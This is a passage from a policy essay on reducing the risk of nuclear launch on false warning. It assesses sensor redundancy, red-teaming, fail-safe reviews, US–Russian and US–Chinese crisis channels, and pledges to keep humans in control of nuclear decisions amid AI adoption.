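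Of the two rules, shooting down satellites seems much riskier. The target might be a harmless satellite whose operator had made a mistake, or a reconnaissance satellite that a rival needed for reassurance that no attack was coming. An attacker could also evade either rule with the repeated postponements described earlier.

A ban on testing such weapons would be easier to monitor, because an unusual re-entry is hard to hide. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set a precedent by prohibiting fractional orbital missiles. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it, but the Soviet Union began dismantling its system in 1982. Even under a ban, a state could test the engine while pretending to change a satellite's orbit, and Russia may have useful data from its tests in the 1960s. Wright and Fetter accept that a test ban might not be decisive in a crisis.

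### Letting the evidence disagree

More time helps little if every source of evidence contains the same error. Engineers could keep satellite and radar data on separate networks, with different software and suppliers, until both reach the people assessing the warning. An intruder would then have to break into two systems to falsify both sets of data.

Separating the systems is expensive, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. Two separate chains would also sometimes disagree during a real attack, which could delay the response. The delay matters much less if the country does not plan to launch on warning.

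Separate warning chains also need to cover every direction an attack could come from. When the Soviet Union developed an orbital weapon that could approach from the south, the United States built a south-facing radar in Florida, which began operating in 1969 and is still in use. It later added one each in Georgia and Texas, but shut both down in 1995. Governments find it hard to keep paying for a second set of sensors when no attack comes.

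Screens could make disagreement between sensors easier to notice. For each sensor, a screen could show whether it has detected the attack, should have detected it but has not, or could not have detected it yet. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack was 91 per cent after one alarm, but fell to 9 per cent when the other sensor found nothing. A screen that showed "unconfirmed" both when the other sensor had found nothing and when it could not have detected an attack yet would hide that difference.

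Changing a display costs much less than building a radar. The strongest objection is that a president with only a few minutes may not absorb the extra detail, so the display would probably help analysts more. An intruder might also alter what the display shows, which is a reason to let analysts see the original data.

Shanahan proposes that leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in written assessments that support nuclear options. This rule might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship much earlier, if the analyst had obeyed it. It would not reveal a forgery by an outsider, and somebody summarising the report could leave out the disclosure.

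### Testing with an opponent

Ordinary tests check whether equipment copes with faults and noise. Shanahan calls for rigorous adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which a friendly team tries to deceive the system as an enemy would. This testing would include systems outside the nuclear command that influence its decisions. He warns that no present simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, so exercises are necessary but not enough.

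The most useful result of the correction test would be how long each step takes. The team could insert false tracks into an exercise and record when somebody became suspicious, when they proved the error and when the stop order reached the crews. If most of the delay came before anybody became suspicious, a faster communications link would help little.

Making such a test realistic is dangerous because operators may mistake it for a real attack, as they did with a simulated one at NORAD in November 1979. Testers can use a separate network, but then they learn less about the real one. They can also test only the tricks they think of, and an enemy may think of others.

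### What fail-safe reviews can find

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses across the whole nuclear system, including those that no single office is responsible for. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic assessments of the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of reviews designed to take account of AI.

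She argues that AI weakens three assumptions behind earlier reviews, namely that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would therefore need people from both groups, and would have to cover intelligence and cyber systems as well as the launch chain.

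Congress ordered the latest known American review in its defence law for fiscal year 2022. The review was to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems, including the risk from cyber threats. Its findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it examined AI or falsified data. The best-known earlier review took place in the early 1990s, and software now changes much too fast for reviews 30 years apart.

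A review is cheap compared with the systems it examines, and a state can carry one out without telling its rivals anything. The main weakness of a secret review is that the government can ignore embarrassing findings, and its rivals get no evidence that anything has improved.

### What rivals can tell each other

Countries can prevent some false alarms by notifying each other in advance of missile launches that their sensors will detect. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles, including the planned date, launch area and target area. Russia took over the agreement, which is legally separate from New START, and said it would continue to observe it after suspending New START in 2023.

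Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway's notice in 1995 probably didn't reach them. An attacker could also use a notice to disguise a real attack, because operators are less suspicious of an alarm that matches one, so they should still check that the rocket follows the announced path.

Sharing live warning data would let each side check an alarm against the other's sensors. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado, in case computer date errors caused a false alarm. Later in 2000, the two presidents signed a memorandum to create a permanent centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

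Sharing early-warning data would be weak protection against a rival planning an attack, because the rival could falsify its data or cut the link. It could be very good protection against a third party. If someone made false Russian missiles appear in the American warning network, Russia would have a strong reason to help expose them. However, sharing data would also reveal something about how well each side's sensors work.

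Hotlines have a similar limitation, because an attacker could also deny having launched missiles. Suppose an innocent government would always deny it, and an attacker would deny it 95 per cent of the time. If the chance of attack was 50 per cent before the call, a denial would reduce it only to about 49 per cent. A hotline is much more useful if the caller can supply evidence that the other side can check, such as live images of missile bases or an explanation that fits the sensor data.

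War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how Washington and Moscow built their crisis communication links. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1987 agreement added risk-reduction centres, and in 2013 the two sides extended their work to cyber crises. They could now use the centres to discuss a suspected intrusion into a warning network.

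A 1971 agreement addresses the problem more directly. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it found signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not ban interference. New START did ban interference with the satellites and other national equipment used to verify that treaty, but the ban expired with it. A new pledge could explicitly protect warning satellites and NC3.

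Such a pledge would be easiest to enforce against physical attacks on satellites, which leave visible damage. Software intrusions are harder to detect and attribute. States also want to keep the option of disrupting an enemy's command networks, many of which carry both nuclear and conventional traffic.

| Arrangement | What it offers a person checking an alarm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian hotline, 1963 | A way to ask the other government | Appears to remain in force |
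| Accident agreement, 1971 | Notice of unidentified objects or interference | No end date; appears to remain in force |
| Risk-reduction centres, 1987 | A permanent route for notices | Appear to remain in force |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Notice of long-range missile launches | Appears to remain in force |
| Joint warning centre, 2000 | The other side's sensor data | Signed but never opened |
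| New START | Protection for satellites used in verification | Expired in February 2026 |
| US–Chinese military hotline | A way to reach the other military | Restored in 2023 but little used |
| US–Chinese AI incident channel | A way to report AI accidents or attacks | Agreed in September 2026; details unsettled |

China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but have made limited use of it since. China suspended the line during a moment of tension, when a person checking a false warning would most need it.

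ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says that by mid-November disagreements between the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over the memorandum's scope were slowing the work. It adds that existing arrangements are better suited to accidental collisions at sea or in the air than to a nuclear crisis.

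### Promises that a human will decide

Many governments have focused on promising that people will control nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government put the same sentence in its account of their meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk he would not call this an agreement, but he considered it a success by the standards of US–Chinese arms control.

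The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but their agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons. McGuire, who helped develop the American position, thinks AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", especially in early warning, while the president keeps the decision.

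The American promise of 2022, which the head of STRATCOM repeated in the testimony quoted earlier, was broader because it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision. Britain and France made similar promises that year, although Shanahan notes that the three countries' joint paper never mentions AI. An early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included similar language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

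In a statement of policy in section 1638 of the US defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. Vaddi thinks this may require human action beyond the president's decision, such as by a regional commander. The principle is a useful safeguard against automatic launch, but it doesn't address whether the warning behind the order was true.

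In late 2025, more than 100 countries voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. China's account of the summit added that AI must remain under human control. The channel has no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks, which describes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

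Before the November summit, it was unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer on each side, as an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. That would help if an AI agent broke into a warning network and the victim suspected a deliberate attack, but only if the company responsible had noticed the break-in.

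Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made using AI. He also described the promise more narrowly, as applying to any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither version defines "involved". The narrower version would allow an automatic ship gun, but it is unclear whether a shot from an orbital interceptor over China would count as a major operation.

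Neither government included this understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, mentions a planned action plan on "strategic stability". That plan could eventually define which decisions people must make, but so far Bessent's description is the only evidence of the November promise.

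### Why the promise is hard to check

Analysts can count missile silos from space but cannot see whether software or an officer would send the order to fire. To find out, inspectors would have to examine secret code and communications, which would show a rival where the system was weak. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Vaddi calls military secrecy about AI a major obstacle to making the 2024 promise meaningful.

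States could show each other less sensitive parts of their launch procedures, for example by demonstrating that crews must turn keys by hand, or by inviting observers to an exercise without revealing codes or targets. This would be some evidence that launches are not fully automatic, but it would reveal little about whether the crews could refuse or would simply approve whatever appeared on their screens.

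A state could also keep its promise and still launch by mistake if false data convinced the person deciding. The American wording about "informing" the decision is better, but an analyst who unknowingly passes on a false report would still satisfy it. To cover false data, a promise would have to specify what evidence a leader must have before launching and how people must check it.

### How much depends on the adversary?

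The table ranks the measures from those that need no cooperation to those that depend most on a rival's good faith.

| Measure | What it needs from a rival | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor chains, better displays, red-teaming, fail-safe reviews | Nothing | A new deception may defeat every check |
| Giving up launch on warning, protecting a successor | Nothing, though the rival should believe that retaliation would survive | The rival may see an opportunity to attack |
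| Lower alert levels | Nothing to begin; similar restraint to avoid a race | A crisis may reverse the change |
| Launch notices, a ban on orbital weapon tests | Compliance in peacetime | Notices may disguise an attack |
| Hotlines, shared warning data | Honest answers in a crisis | The rival may lie or close the link |
| Non-interference and human-control pledges | Restraint that is hard to verify | Cheating may remain hidden |

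This ranking favours measures that a state can take alone, but those measures mostly protect against the state's own mistakes. Suppose two rivals have the same small chance of launching on a false warning. If one reduced its chance to zero, that would only halve the total danger, and its people could still die if somebody deceived the other side. Each state therefore has a selfish reason to want its rival to have reliable sensors, leaders who would survive an attack, and enough time to check an alarm.
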